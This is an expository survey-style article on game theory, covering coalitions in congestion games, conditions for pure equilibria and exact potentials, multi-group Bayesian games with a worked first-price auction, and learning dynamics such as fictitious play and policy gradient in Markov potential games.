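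Of the five ways to divide four drivers into groups, only three-and-one has no stable outcome, so instability doesn't simply grow with group size. With two pairs, or one pair and two single drivers, each pair can put one member on each road, for a total cost to the pair of 24. Moving either member would put both on a road with three users and raise the pair's cost to 32. If all four drivers form one group, any outcome with a total cost of 48 is stable.

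### When a stable outcome survives

Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky prove that a pure equilibrium always exists if no group has more than two members and the game is simple, meaning that each driver chooses one road from the same list. Each road's cost must be non-negative and rise with the number of users, but it can otherwise follow any curve.

The proof starts from a pure equilibrium of the game without groups. Drivers are interchangeable, so they can swap places, without changing the number on each road, until the two members of every pair are on different roads where possible. A pair split this way cannot gain. A member who moves to a third road does no better there, because the numbers were already in equilibrium, and her move doesn't help her partner on the other road. If one road is so crowded that some pairs must have both members on it, those pairs move one member away whenever that lowers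 their total. This process stops because there are only finitely many such pairs, and the result is an equilibrium.

If a group of three drivers uses two roads, at least two of them must be on the same road. One of those two may switch roads purely to help the other, as driver 2 does.

The single-road condition matters too. In another of their examples, three drivers must each use two out of three roads, and a road costs each of its users 0, 3 or 4 when one, two or three drivers use it. Two of the drivers form a group. When they choose different pairs of roads, the outsider's cost is 6 if she takes the remaining pair and 7 if she copies either of them. The group's total cost is 12 in the first case and 11 in the second. She keeps avoiding the group's choices, and the group keeps changing them to match hers, so even a group of two can remove the stable outcome.

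Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved in 2006 that a simple game has a pure equilibrium, however the drivers are grouped, if costs are weakly convex, meaning that each extra driver raises a road's cost by at least as much as the previous one did. The four-driver example doesn't meet this condition, because the increases are 12, 4 and 2. The third driver adds much less cost than the second, which is why the group is willing to crowd one road to empty the other.

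The example has a stable outcome under a weaker condition than convexity. Keep the costs for one and two users at 0 and 12, and let c be the cost for three. The group prefers the uneven split if 2c is below 36, and driver 4 prefers the even one if c is above 12, so the cycle appears only when c is between 12 and 18. The even split is already stable when c is 18, while convexity would require c to be at least 24.

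### Why an exact potential requires linear costs

A game can lose its potential and still have a pure equilibrium. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky prove that a simple game with at least one group of one and at least one group of two has an exact potential if and only if costs are linear, meaning that every extra driver adds the same amount to a road's cost. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2008), in *Atomic congestion games among coalitions*, had already found a potential for linear costs, so the newer result is that linear costs are necessary.

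Three drivers are enough to see why. Drivers 1 and 2 form a group and driver 3 is alone. Road A costs a₁, a₂ or a₃ per driver for one, two or three users, and road B costs b₁, b₂ or b₃. Start with everybody on A and go round a loop of four moves:

| Move | Change in the mover's cost |
|---|---|
| The group sends driver 2 to B | (a₂ + b₁) − 2a₃ |
| Driver 3 goes to B | b₂ − a₂ |
| The group brings driver 2 back to A | 2a₂ − (a₁ + b₂) |
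| Driver 3 goes back to A | a₃ − b₁ |

In a game with an exact potential, these changes must sum to zero. The terms for road B cancel, which leaves 2a₂ − a₁ − a₃ = 0, or

a₃ − a₂ = a₂ − a₁

The third driver must add exactly as much to the cost of A as the second did. A similar loop that starts with everyone on B gives the same condition for B. In a larger population, fixing the routes of everyone except one pair and one unpaired driver recreates this three-driver game at any level of traffic, so the condition applies along the whole cost curve.

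With costs of 0, 12 and 16 on both roads, the changes around the loop sum to 8, so there is no exact potential. The outcome is still easy to predict, because the pair does best with one member on each road whatever driver 3 does. Driver 3 then pays 12 on either road, so nobody has a reason to move again.

These results use a group's total cost. If each member is instead assigned the group's average cost, the pair's two changes in the loop are halved while driver 3's stay the same, and the sum becomes half of (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₁). This is positive whenever congestion raises costs, so a population with groups of one and two has no exact potential even if costs are linear. With linear costs, multiplying each group's average by its size restores the exact potential without changing anyone's choices, so any sequence of improving moves still ends. If all groups are the same size, averaging preserves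 the exact potential.

### Neighbours' payoffs

Groups that share payoffs equally are a special case of the model in *Social Context Games* (Ashlagi, Krysta and Tennenholtz, 2008). The model adds two things to an ordinary game: a graph that links each player to its neighbours, and a rule for combining their payoffs. Each player still chooses its own action. *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest* (Rothe, 2021) describes the four rules studied in the 2008 paper. Under "surplus collaboration", a player maximises the average payoff of itself and its neighbours. If the graph consists of separate clusters in which everyone is linked to everyone else, this is the same as players choosing separately and pooling payoffs within each cluster. Under "rank competition", the population is also divided into clusters, but the members of each cluster compete over who does best.

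Ashlagi and colleagues ask which of these contexts leave a pure equilibrium when each player picks one resource. They conclude that the social context games with pure equilibria are not potential games, so if play settles in these games, something other than a potential must explain it. This holds for the classes in general, but linear costs can preserve a potential in some of their games.

In *Social Context in Potential Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik add the costs of a player's friends to its own and prove that a game keeps an exact potential under every pattern of friendships if and only if it is equivalent to a congestion game with linear costs. For pooled groups, their potential is Rosenthal's plus one term for each pair of groupmates on the same road, equal to the amount by which an extra driver raises that road's cost. This potential reduces to Rosenthal's when there are no groups and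 equals the total cost when all drivers are in one group.

Their proof also shows why other cost curves fail. Suppose i and h are friends, and i and a third player j take turns to move around a loop, so that j moves between i's move away and i's move back. Because i now counts h's cost as well, the changes sum to zero only if i's two moves change h's cost by equal and opposite amounts. The harm i does to h therefore can't depend on what j is doing. This holds on a road with linear costs, where a new arrival always slows the other users by the same amount, but on any other road the effect depends on how many users are already there.

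Even with linear costs, a pure equilibrium may not exist if some vehicles slow the road more than others. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with two roads on which each vehicle's cost equals the total weight of traffic. Vehicles of weight 1, 1 and 4 form a group, and a vehicle of weight 9 is alone. If the group has one road to itself, its members pay 6 each, or 18 in total. Moving the vehicle of weight 4 to the outsider's road lowers the total to 13 + 2 + 2 = 17. The outsider now pays 13, so it switches roads and pays 11. That raises the group's total to 26, so its two light vehicles switch too, one after the other, which lowers the total to 20 and then 18. The group again has a road to itself, and the cycle repeats with the roads reversed. Without pooling, weighted players with linear costs do have a pure equilibrium, according to *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic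 congestion games* (2020).

### Coordination without pooling

Groups can also coordinate without sharing payoffs. In a "partition equilibrium", a group changes its members' actions together only if at least one member gains and none loses. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2019), in *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures*, report that earlier researchers proved such an equilibrium always exists when each player picks one resource and costs strictly rise with use. The even split in the four-driver example is a partition equilibrium. Driver 2's move to B would reduce driver 1's cost by 12 but raise the costs of drivers 2 and 3 by 4 each, so the group would not make it. Coordination alone therefore leaves the even split stable, but pooling makes the move worthwhile for the whole group, because driver 1's saving exceeds the others' combined extra cost of 8.

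That guarantee depends on groups fixed in advance and roads that only get slower with use. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) drops both assumptions. It simulates 15 vehicles, 10 of them autonomous, on two routes with traffic lights that adapt to the flow. At first every vehicle takes the same route, and none would gain by switching on its own. If three autonomous vehicles switch together, each arrives sooner once the lights have adjusted, so they can upset the equilibrium without sharing payoffs. Other drivers arrive later.

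If drivers can choose whom to pool with, there may be no stable way to divide them into groups. *Cooperate or Compete* (Sultana and Kavitha, 2024) studies this for identical players on parallel links, where communication reduces each group's payoff. A new group forms only if its members would gain however everyone else regrouped in response. If one link is far better than the rest, a single group of all the players is stable as long as the reduction is small. If several links are comparable but there are fewer of them than players, no division is stable when the reduction is small, and players may keep leaving one group for another. A larger reduction can then make some divisions stable. Sharing a group's payoff unequally wouldn't help, because if any way of splitting it makes a division stable under a given equilibrium, an equal split does too.

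### What remains without a pure equilibrium

The four-driver game still has an equilibrium, as every finite game does, but it requires randomisation. Let driver 1 always take A and driver 3 always take B, while drivers 2 and 4 each toss a coin. Drivers 2 and 4 are then indifferent between the roads. If driver 1 or driver 3 switched roads, the group's expected total would rise from 34 to 42.5. This is an equilibrium under both joint and separate choice.

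In this equilibrium, group members have an average cost of about 11.33 each and driver 4 has a cost of 14, compared with 12 for each driver when nobody pools. The four drivers' costs total 48 in every outcome that occurs, so the group gains exactly what driver 4 loses. An observer who saw only the average costs might not notice the instability.

If the cycle's four moves follow one another at equal intervals, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, just as it would with two independent coin tosses. Average play can then match the randomised equilibrium even though the drivers keep changing their choices. This match comes from the symmetry of the example, and a given learning rule may not produce it in other games.

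Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* that repeated best responses tend to cycle, so outcomes need to be judged without assuming that play stops. They prove that, in some games where cooperating players maximise their joint payoff, long-run total welfare has a guaranteed minimum even when no stable outcome exists. The guarantee weakens slowly, with the logarithm of the number of players.

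Instability also depends on drivers being indivisible. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) treats traffic as a continuous flow, so a fleet can send any fraction of its vehicles down each road. In that model, an equilibrium always exists between a fleet that minimises its total travel time and a population of selfish drivers, even with private information.

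When a pure equilibrium still exists under pooling, it can be a poor one. With linear costs and separate groups, total cost in the worst pure equilibrium can reach four times the minimum, according to *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (2019). The paper also analyses a simple game in which players sort themselves into two clusters. In the worst equilibrium of that game, welfare is half the best possible if all players are selfish or if they all care about everyone, but it can fall to a third if players care only about their own group.

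## A model of several groups with private types

The traffic examples covered rival groups and the team-theory models covered private types, but neither covered both. Yuan and colleagues combine them in what they call a multi-group Bayesian game. Members of a group know each other's types, while outsiders know only how likely each type is. The paper defines equilibrium for such games, shows how to turn them into ordinary games, and gives a test for whether a game has a potential function. It does not cover how agents might learn to reach an equilibrium.

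### The game and its equilibrium

Because groupmates know each other's types, each group has a single type, the list of its members' types. The paper's main example is a first-price sealed-bid auction. The highest bidder wins, pays their bid, and earns the item's value to them minus that bid. Losers earn nothing. Bidder 1 is alone in group 1, and bidders 2 and 3 form group 2.

| | Possible values of the item | Possible bids |
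|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 100 or 110 | 57 or 68 |
| **Bidder 2** | 108 or 93 | 70 or 90 |
| **Bidder 3** | 78 or 95 | 30 or 80 |

Everybody knows how likely each combination of values is:

| Values of bidders 2 and 3 | 108, 78 | 108, 95 | 93, 78 | 93, 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1's value is 100** | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| **Bidder 1's value is 110** | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
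| **Total** | 0.325 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.325 |

The paper lists these probabilities twice, and one listing has 0.2 where the table has 0.02. Only 0.02 makes them sum to 1. If bidders 2 and 3 have values of 108 and 78, they put the chance that bidder 1's value is 100 at 0.125 / 0.325, or about 38 per cent.

In the cooperative version of the model, which combines joint choice with pooled payoffs, a plan for group l, written sₗ, assigns a joint action to each type the group might have. The plans s* form a multi-group Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every group l and every type Tₗ it might have, the joint action sₗ*(Tₗ) maximises

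Σ p(T₋ₗ | Tₗ) × Cₗ(T₋ₗ, Tₗ; s*₋ₗ(T₋ₗ), Aₗ)

over all the joint actions Aₗ open to the group. The sum runs over T₋ₗ, the possible types of the other groups. The term s*₋ₗ(T₋ₗ) stands for the actions that the other groups' plans assign to those types, and Cₗ is group l's pooled payoff. In words, whatever types its members turn out to have, no group can raise its expected pooled payoff by choosing a different joint action, given its beliefs and the other groups' plans. This is a team-Nash equilibrium with private types added.

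### Turning each group type into a player

Searching for an equilibrium among plans is awkward, so Yuan and colleagues convert the game into one without private information. Every possible type of every group becomes a separate player. In the auction, bidder 1 becomes two players, one for a value of 100 and one for 110, and group 2 becomes four players, one for each column of the table above. Each of bidder 1's players picks one of two bids, and each of group 2's players picks one of four joint bids, so there are 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination is a complete plan for both groups.

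The payoff of the player who stands for type Tₗ of group l is

Ĉ = Σ p(T₋ₗ, Tₗ) × Cₗ(T₋ₗ, Tₗ; actions chosen for those types)

This sum uses the joint probability of all the types, where the equilibrium condition uses the probability of the others' types given Tₗ. It therefore equals the sum in the equilibrium condition multiplied by p(Tₗ), the probability that the group has type Tₗ. Suppose the members of group 2 have values of 108 and 95, which happens with probability 0.07. If they bid 90 and 80, bidder 2 wins and earns 18, or 9 per member. If they bid 70 and 30, bidder 2 still wins and earns 38, or 19 per member. Switching to the lower bids raises each member's payoff by 10 when the group has these values, and raises the corresponding player's payoff in the converted game by 0.07 × 10 = 0.7.

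In the paper, the converted game is called the multi-group ex-ante agent game. "Ex ante" refers to the phase in which no player yet knows even its own type (Brown University, *Bayesian Games*).

The first theorem about the conversion is that equilibria correspond one to one, so a set of plans is an equilibrium of the original game if and only if the matching choices are a Nash equilibrium of the converted game. This is because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number p(Tₗ) doesn't change which action is best. An action is therefore best for a player in the converted game exactly when it is best for the group that has that type.

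The second theorem is that the conversion preserves a potential. Suppose the original game has a potential F for every combination of types, so that F changes by as much as a group's pooled payoff whenever that group alone changes its joint action. Then the converted game has the potential

F̂(plans) = Σ p(T) × F(T; actions the plans assign to T)

To see why, suppose one player of the converted game changes its action. This has no effect in the combinations of types where its group has some other type. In each of the remaining combinations, F and the group's pooled payoff change by the same amount. The conversion uses p(T₋ₗ, Tₗ) so that both changes are weighted by the same probabilities and stay equal.

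Neither theorem is surprising for groups that choose jointly, because such a group is a single player with a longer type and a longer list of actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on STP Approach to Finite Games* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same conversion for individual players and reports that it preserves a potential.

The formula for F̂ has the same form as the value of a plan in team theory, with groups in place of members and F in place of the common payoff. Finding the plans with the highest potential is therefore a team problem, and has the difficulty that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved for such problems.

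### When only the converted game has a potential

Yuan and colleagues point out that their method also works if the original game has no potential but the converted game has one. This can happen when there are at least three groups. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and only player 3, who otherwise takes no part, sees a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 when their choices match and loses 1 when they differ. If it lands tails, the payoffs are reversed. Neither version has a potential, because one of the two players always wants to switch. But players 1 and 2 don't see the coin, so each expects 0 whatever they choose. The converted game therefore has a constant potential, and every combination of choices is an equilibrium.

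Even a slight bias in the coin breaks the cancellation. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so the game no longer has a potential.

With only two groups, the converted game has a potential only if the original game has one for every combination of types that can occur. Suppose the players corresponding to one type of each group move around a loop, each changing its action and then changing back. Their choices affect each other only in the combination where both types occur. The total gain around the loop is therefore the total gain in that combination multiplied by its probability, and gains in other combinations cannot offset it. This result applies to the auction and to the routing example with a pair of drivers and a third on her own.

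### The potential equation

To test the converted game for a potential, Yuan and colleagues use a system of linear equations. If a game has a potential, each player's payoff splits into two parts:

player's payoff = potential + a remainder that does not depend on the player's own action

When a player changes its action, the remainder stays the same, so the payoff and the potential change by equal amounts. The potential and the remainders are the unknowns, and there is one equation for each player at each combination of choices. The game has a potential if and only if this system of equations has a solution.

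The potential of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the number of players who defect. It solves the equations if each player's remainder is 5 when the other cooperates and −1 when the other defects. In the modified version, the second player earns 2 from mutual defection. The first player's equations still give a potential of 2 for mutual defection, but the second player's give 3, so the system has no solution.

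Yuan and colleagues write the whole system as

Λξ = ΨPᵀ

where P lists the probabilities of the types, Ψ comes from the payoffs, Λ consists of zeros and ones, and ξ holds the unknown potential and remainders. For the auction, this means 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 equations in 3,072 unknowns.

The model uses the semi-tensor product, a way of multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, for bookkeeping. A choice between two actions becomes a column with a single 1, either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The product of two such columns is a longer column, also with a single 1, whose position identifies the pair of actions. If the first player defects and the second cooperates, the product of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying this by the list of the first player's payoffs, (5, 0, 6, 1), gives the third entry, 6. Any payoff in a finite game can be written this way, so a computer can assemble the system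 automatically.

Most of the equations are redundant. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, proved that a game has a potential if and only if every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' choices has one. For two players, they subtract one player's table of payoffs from the other's and call the entries r. The game has a potential if and only if

rᵢⱼ − rᵢₙ − rₘⱼ + rₘₙ = 0

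for every row i except the last, m, and every column j except the last, n. That is (m − 1)(n − 1) checks, the smallest number that is enough. With ten actions each, the two players need 81 checks, where an older test that goes through every pair of rows and every pair of columns needs 2,025.

This makes the problem much smaller for pooled groups. Two players who represent different types of the same group never affect each other, because the group cannot have both types at once. If there are only two groups, players from different groups meet in one combination of types. In the auction, each of the eight combinations needs (2 − 1)(4 − 1) = 3 checks, so 24 checks replace the 6,144 equations.

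Play may still settle when a game fails the test. The routing example has two drivers in one group and a third on her own, and it can fail just because averaging over groups of unequal size removes the exact potential, as it did in the traffic games without private types. A game has a weighted potential if multiplying each player's payoff by the right number gives it an exact one. Cheng and colleagues note that such games share the good properties of potential games but are hard to recognise when the weights are unknown. Here the weights are the group sizes, so it would be sensible to run the test on group totals rather than averages from the start.

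### An auction without a contest

Yuan and colleagues report that the auction has a potential function and four equilibria. In all four, bidder 2 bids 70 and bidder 3 bids 30, whatever their values. Bidder 1 has two possible values and may bid either 57 or 68 for each, which gives the four equilibria.

This is easy to check by hand because bidder 1 can never win. Bidder 1's highest bid is 68, and bidder 2's lowest is 70. Bidder 1 earns nothing with either bid, so it has no reason to prefer one. Group 2 always wins and only needs to do so at the lowest price. With bids of 70 and 30, it pays 70 and earns 38 or 23, depending on bidder 2's value. Every other joint bid earns less. Neither group's payoff depends on what the other does, so the sum of their payoffs is a potential, and the test had to succeed.

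In the published calculation, the list of bidder 2's payoffs begins 38, 38, which doesn't fit the bids. The second entry should be the payoff when bidder 3 makes the higher bid. If that bid is 80, bidder 3 wins and bidder 2 earns 0. An entry of 38 would be right if bidder 3's higher bid were below 70, but group 2 would then have two equally good joint bids for each of its four types, and the auction would have 64 equilibria. The reported number of equilibria is four, which matches a bid of 80.

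A small change turns the example into a real contest. Let bidder 1 bid 75 instead of 68, and take the case where the values are 100, 108 and 78. Start with bids of 57, 70 and 30:

| Move | Change in the mover's pooled payoff |
|---|---|
| Bidder 1 raises the bid to 75 and wins | 0 to 25: +25 |
| Group 2 raises bidder 2's bid to 90 and wins | 0 to 9: +9 |
| Bidder 1 goes back to 57 | 0 to 0: 0 |
| Group 2 goes back to 70 | 9 to 19: +10 |

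The changes sum to 44, not 0, so the auction no longer has a potential. It still has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In it, bidder 1 always bids 75. Group 2 bids 70 and 80 if its values are 93 and 95, and otherwise has bidder 2 bid 90. Group 2 always wins, and bidder 1 would also lose with its other bid. The published algorithm would not find this equilibrium, because it stops once it finds no potential.

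Auction theorists usually study games in which bidders can outbid each other. In the model of *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025), all bidders choose from the same set of bids, and a strategy may assign each value a probability distribution over bids. The paper also analyzes approximate equilibria. The group model could accommodate all of these features, but searching for pure equilibria through a potential could not handle them all.

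### Equilibria that the algorithm misses

When there is a potential, the algorithm looks for the plans that maximise it. These plans are equilibria, but there may be others, although Yuan and colleagues say that there are none. *Matrix Expression of Bayesian Game* (Cheng and Li, 2021) restates Monderer and Shapley's theorem that a combination of choices is an equilibrium exactly when no single player can raise the potential by changing its own action. A combination can meet this condition without having the highest potential overall, as both playing B did in the coordination game.

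The equilibrium that the algorithm misses may even be the better one. Suppose two groups, each with one member and one type, choose between a safe action A and a risky action B. A always yields a payoff of 1. B yields 2 if the other group also plays B, and −3 if it doesn't.

| | Second group plays A | Second group plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First group plays A** | payoffs 1, 1; potential 3 | payoffs 1, −3; potential −1 |
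| **First group plays B** | payoffs −3, 1; potential −1 | payoffs 2, 2; potential 0 |

The potential is highest when both groups play A, so the algorithm returns only that outcome. Both groups playing B is also an equilibrium, because a group that switched alone would receive 1 instead of 2. This equilibrium gives everyone twice the payoff they get when both groups play A.

The remedy is to compare each combination with those that differ from it in one player's action. In the auction, this takes 14 comparisons for each of the 1,024 combinations and confirms the four equilibria.

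### Members who choose separately

Yuan and colleagues also define a "strongly" multi-group Bayesian Nash equilibrium for groups whose members know each other's types but keep their own payoffs. They took the term from *Verification and Dynamics of Group-Based Potential Games* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), which used it for games without private information.

The paper describes these members as choosing independently, but its formula imposes a stricter condition. For each type of the group, one joint action must give every member the highest expected payoff that member could get from any joint action. When members choose independently, each ordinarily compares only the outcomes it can reach by changing its own action.

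When the values of bidders 2 and 3 in the auction are 108 and 95, bidder 2 would most like the pair to bid 70 and 30, which earns bidder 2 38. Bidder 3 would most like them to bid 70 and 80, which wins bidder 3 the item and earns 15. No joint bid is best for both, so the auction has no "strongly" equilibrium. Yuan and colleagues give no worked example of this version, saying that the steps are similar. If each bidder controls only their own bid, there is an equilibrium in which they bid 90 and 80, because bidder 2 would lose the item by dropping to 70 and bidder 3 loses whether they bid 30 or 80.

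The test for a "strongly" potential game is just as demanding. Whenever a group changes its joint action, every member's payoff has to change by the same amount as the potential, and so by the same amount as each groupmate's. No member can gain at a groupmate's expense, and each already wants what the group wants, so pooling payoffs makes no difference.

The conversion also works when agents choose separately and receive the pooled payoff. Each member of a group becomes a separate player for each type the group might have. If a potential tracks the pooled payoff whenever the group changes any of its members' actions, it also does so when only one member's action changes. The second theorem therefore still holds, and if players make improvements one at a time, the improvements must end.

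They may end at a worse outcome. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 have values of 108 and 78 and bid 90 and 80, which pays each of them 9. If bidder 2 alone drops to 70, bidder 3 wins at a price above what the item is worth to them, and the pooled payoff falls to −1. If bidder 3 alone drops to 30, nothing changes. No single change helps, although bids of 70 and 30 would pay each of them 19. Going through every combination of plans for the three bidders gives these totals:

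| Arrangement in group 2 | Number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Members choose jointly and pool their payoffs | 4 |
| Members choose separately and pool their payoffs | 32 |
| Members choose separately and keep their own payoffs | 16 |
| "Strongly" equilibrium | 0 |

The 32 include the original four. In the other 28, group 2 at least sometimes pays 90 for the item when it could have paid 70.

Pooling still helps group 2. If the members keep their own payoffs, they pay 90 in every equilibrium whenever bidder 3's value is 95, which happens 39.5 per cent of the time. Bidder 3 has a reason to compete with bidder 2, and only a bid of 90 keeps bidder 3 out. With joint choice and pooled payoffs, the group always pays 70. The seller receives less as a result. Economists call a group that bids this way a bidding ring.

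### How quickly the number of plans grows

The auction is about as large as an example can be if somebody is to list every combination. If a group has m members, each with e types and g actions, it has eᵐ possible types and gᵐ joint actions. The number of plans is the number of joint actions raised to the power of the number of types. With two types and two actions per member, that gives:

| Members | Types of the group | Joint actions | Plans when members know each other's types | Plans when each member knows only its own type |
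|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16¹⁶, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 |

Two groups of three have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of plans between them. Storing one potential value for each combination would take about two million gigabytes, not counting the equations.

Much of this growth comes from listing whole plans, which is often unnecessary. A group of three can respond to a known plan of the other group by comparing eight joint actions for each of its eight types, which takes 64 calculations. Testing two such groups for a potential takes 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 checks when done separately for each combination of types. The potential then fits into 64 tables of 64 numbers. Finding all the equilibria, or the plans with the highest potential, takes the most computation because it requires comparing complete plans.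 Two groups that take turns improving their plans can avoid this search, but they may stop at an equilibrium as poor as the safe outcome in the table of A and B.

### Related models and the missing dynamics

Yuan and colleagues build on two kinds of model in which everyone knows all the payoffs. One is the multi-cluster game, in which each group maximises its members' average payoff, as in the cooperative version here. Each group appoints a representative to interact with the other representatives over a network. Researchers who study these games, such as Ye, Hu and Lewis in a 2018 paper on games between coalitions, look for procedures that lead the groups to an equilibrium. The multi-group Bayesian game adds private types but has no such procedure.

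The other is the group-based potential game of Li and colleagues, whose paper, judging by its title, covers both a test for a potential and an analysis of dynamics. *Algebraic Verification of Finite Group-Based Potential Games with Vector Payoffs* (Wang and Li, 2022) extends the test to players whose payoffs have several components. Yuan and colleagues applied the algebra to private types, but they list the behaviour of players over time as future work. No follow-up on this seems to have appeared by December 2026.

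*Networked Evolutionary Games with Intergroup Conflict* (2025) presents a related model that does include change over time. It tracks strategies, payoffs and "health points" as groups fight on a network, and scores the results by how well they balance cooperation within groups against the loss of health. It does not address whether groups with private types reach an equilibrium.

Players who take turns improving in a potential game must eventually stop, but the conversion does not by itself describe how real groups would learn. The players in the converted game are types, and a group has only one type at a time. In the auction, the player representing values of 108 and 95 acts in about one round out of 14. What that player earns in a single round also depends on the other groups' types, whereas the theorems concern the player's average earnings over all of those types. A real group would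 have to estimate that average from the few rounds in which it had those values, while the other groups were also changing their plans.

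## Proofs about whether learning groups reach equilibrium

In games with a potential, some learning rules reach an equilibrium even if all agents change at the same time and must estimate their payoffs from experience. Such games include those with a single group and some with several groups. When two groups have opposed interests, most recent results are negative. For more than two groups, the main guarantee requires strong conditions on the payoffs.

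### Learning from past actions

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player counts how often the others have chosen each action, assumes they will keep choosing with those frequencies, and plays a best response. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two players who use the rule keep switching between heads and tails, but over time each shows heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium. Convergence here means that the frequencies settle, even if the players keep changing their actions.

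Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024) write in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in every potential game, though not always the best one for the team. In the earlier example, two groupmates earn 2 at (A,A), 1 at (B,B) and nothing otherwise. Each prefers A only if it expects the other to play A more than a third of the time. If both have played A less often than that, both choose B, which lowers the frequency of A further, so they keep choosing B.

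Log-linear learning can escape from such an outcome. One member at a time reconsiders, while the others repeat their last actions. The member who reconsiders picks each action with a probability proportional to

e^(payoff / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how noisy the choice is. In the long run, the group visits each combination of actions in proportion to e^(common payoff / τ), so it visits the best combination most often. Its average payoff falls short of the best by at most τ log|A|, where |A| is the number of combinations and the logarithm is natural.

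With τ at 0.5, the two groupmates spend 85 per cent of the time at (A,A) and earn 1.82 on average. With τ at 0.1, they spend more than 99.99 per cent of the time there, but reaching it from (B,B) takes about 44,000 revisions on average. At (B,B), a member picks A only once in about 22,000 revisions, and half the time it switches back before its groupmate picks A too.

### Policy gradients in Markov potential games

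In a Markov game, the next state depends on the current state and every player's actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value to a player is the expected sum of that player's discounted rewards. In a Markov potential game, whenever one player alone changes its policy, a single function of all the players' policies changes by exactly as much as that player's value.

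Every Markov game with a single pooled group is a Markov potential game, because all members have the same value. With several groups, a potential in each state is not generally enough, because actions also affect which state comes next. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) explains that it is enough, under a suitable definition, if each player's actions affect only that player's own part of the state. A traffic game with linear costs and groups of equal size also qualifies if the same drivers play it every day, because it has an exact potential and only one state.

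The standard learning rule for these games is independent policy gradient. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each agent works out how much long-run reward each action would bring if the others kept their current policies. The agent adds η times each action's value to that action's probability, where η is a small number, and then adjusts the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, their values are 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. The probabilities first become 0.7 and 0.6, and subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. Natural policy gradient, a common variant, instead multiplies each probability by e^(η × value) and rescales, which gives 0.525 and 0.475.

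All the agents can do this at once. Each agent's slope is also the slope of the potential in that agent's direction, so the potential rises if everyone takes small enough steps. If they all move to their full best responses at the same time, they can overshoot, as the three members did when their actions swung more and more widely.

Researchers measure the speed of these methods by the number of steps needed to come within ε of an equilibrium, meaning no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. If agents know the slopes exactly, 1/ε² steps are enough, up to a constant, so halving ε quadruples that number. Learning is much slower when agents estimate the slopes from samples. Sahitaj and colleagues list successive bounds of 1/ε⁶, 1/ε⁵ and 1/ε⁴·⁵ for this case, all from 2022. Under the last of these, halving ε takes about 23 times as many steps. Sun and colleagues showed in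 2023 that natural policy gradient with exact values needs only 1/ε steps under an additional condition.

Many of these bounds limit the average distance from equilibrium over all rounds. They imply that the agents come close in at least one round, but that round need not be the last. Fox and colleagues proved in 2022 that the final policies converge under natural policy gradient, but they did not give a rate.

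The newest result requires much less information. In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), a player sees the state and its own cost, but not the others' actions. The paper bounds how much players could gain by deviating alone, averaged over T rounds. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. If they update after every cost, and only in the state they are visiting, it shrinks like T^(−2/15). Halving this part of the error takes 16 times as many rounds in the first case and about 181 times as many in the second. Earlier work with this kind of online information had shown only that learning converges eventually.

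Etesami's result also covers games with only an approximate potential. In an α-potential game, some function matches every change in a player's value to within α. The mismatch leaves an error that more training does not remove, along with errors from biased estimates and from each player's influence on the next state. In the traffic game with a pair and a single driver, the changes around the loop of four moves summed to 8, so any function must be off by at least 2 on at least one of those moves.

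### Why the guarantee stops at an equilibrium

Policy gradient stops where no agent's slope points towards an improvement. In a Markov potential game such a point is an equilibrium, but it can be a person-by-person optimum far below the group's best outcome. Suppose the two groupmates choose A with probabilities p and q. The slope of their common payoff is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. If both probabilities are below one third, both fall to zero and the pair ends at (B,B). With small steps, this happens whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 22 per cent of starting points. More data or more exact slope estimates don't prevent this, because the true slopes lead to (B,B).

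Learners avoid the trap if the potential is convex. Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, study players with quadratic costs who each control their own state, such as a position in a flock, and see only that state. If the players in each pair affect each other symmetrically, the game has an exact potential, which the paper assumes is convex. Players who minimise their costs by independent policy gradient then converge to an equilibrium from any start, and the number of steps needed to get within an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the interactions are asymmetric, the players converge to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the asymmetry.

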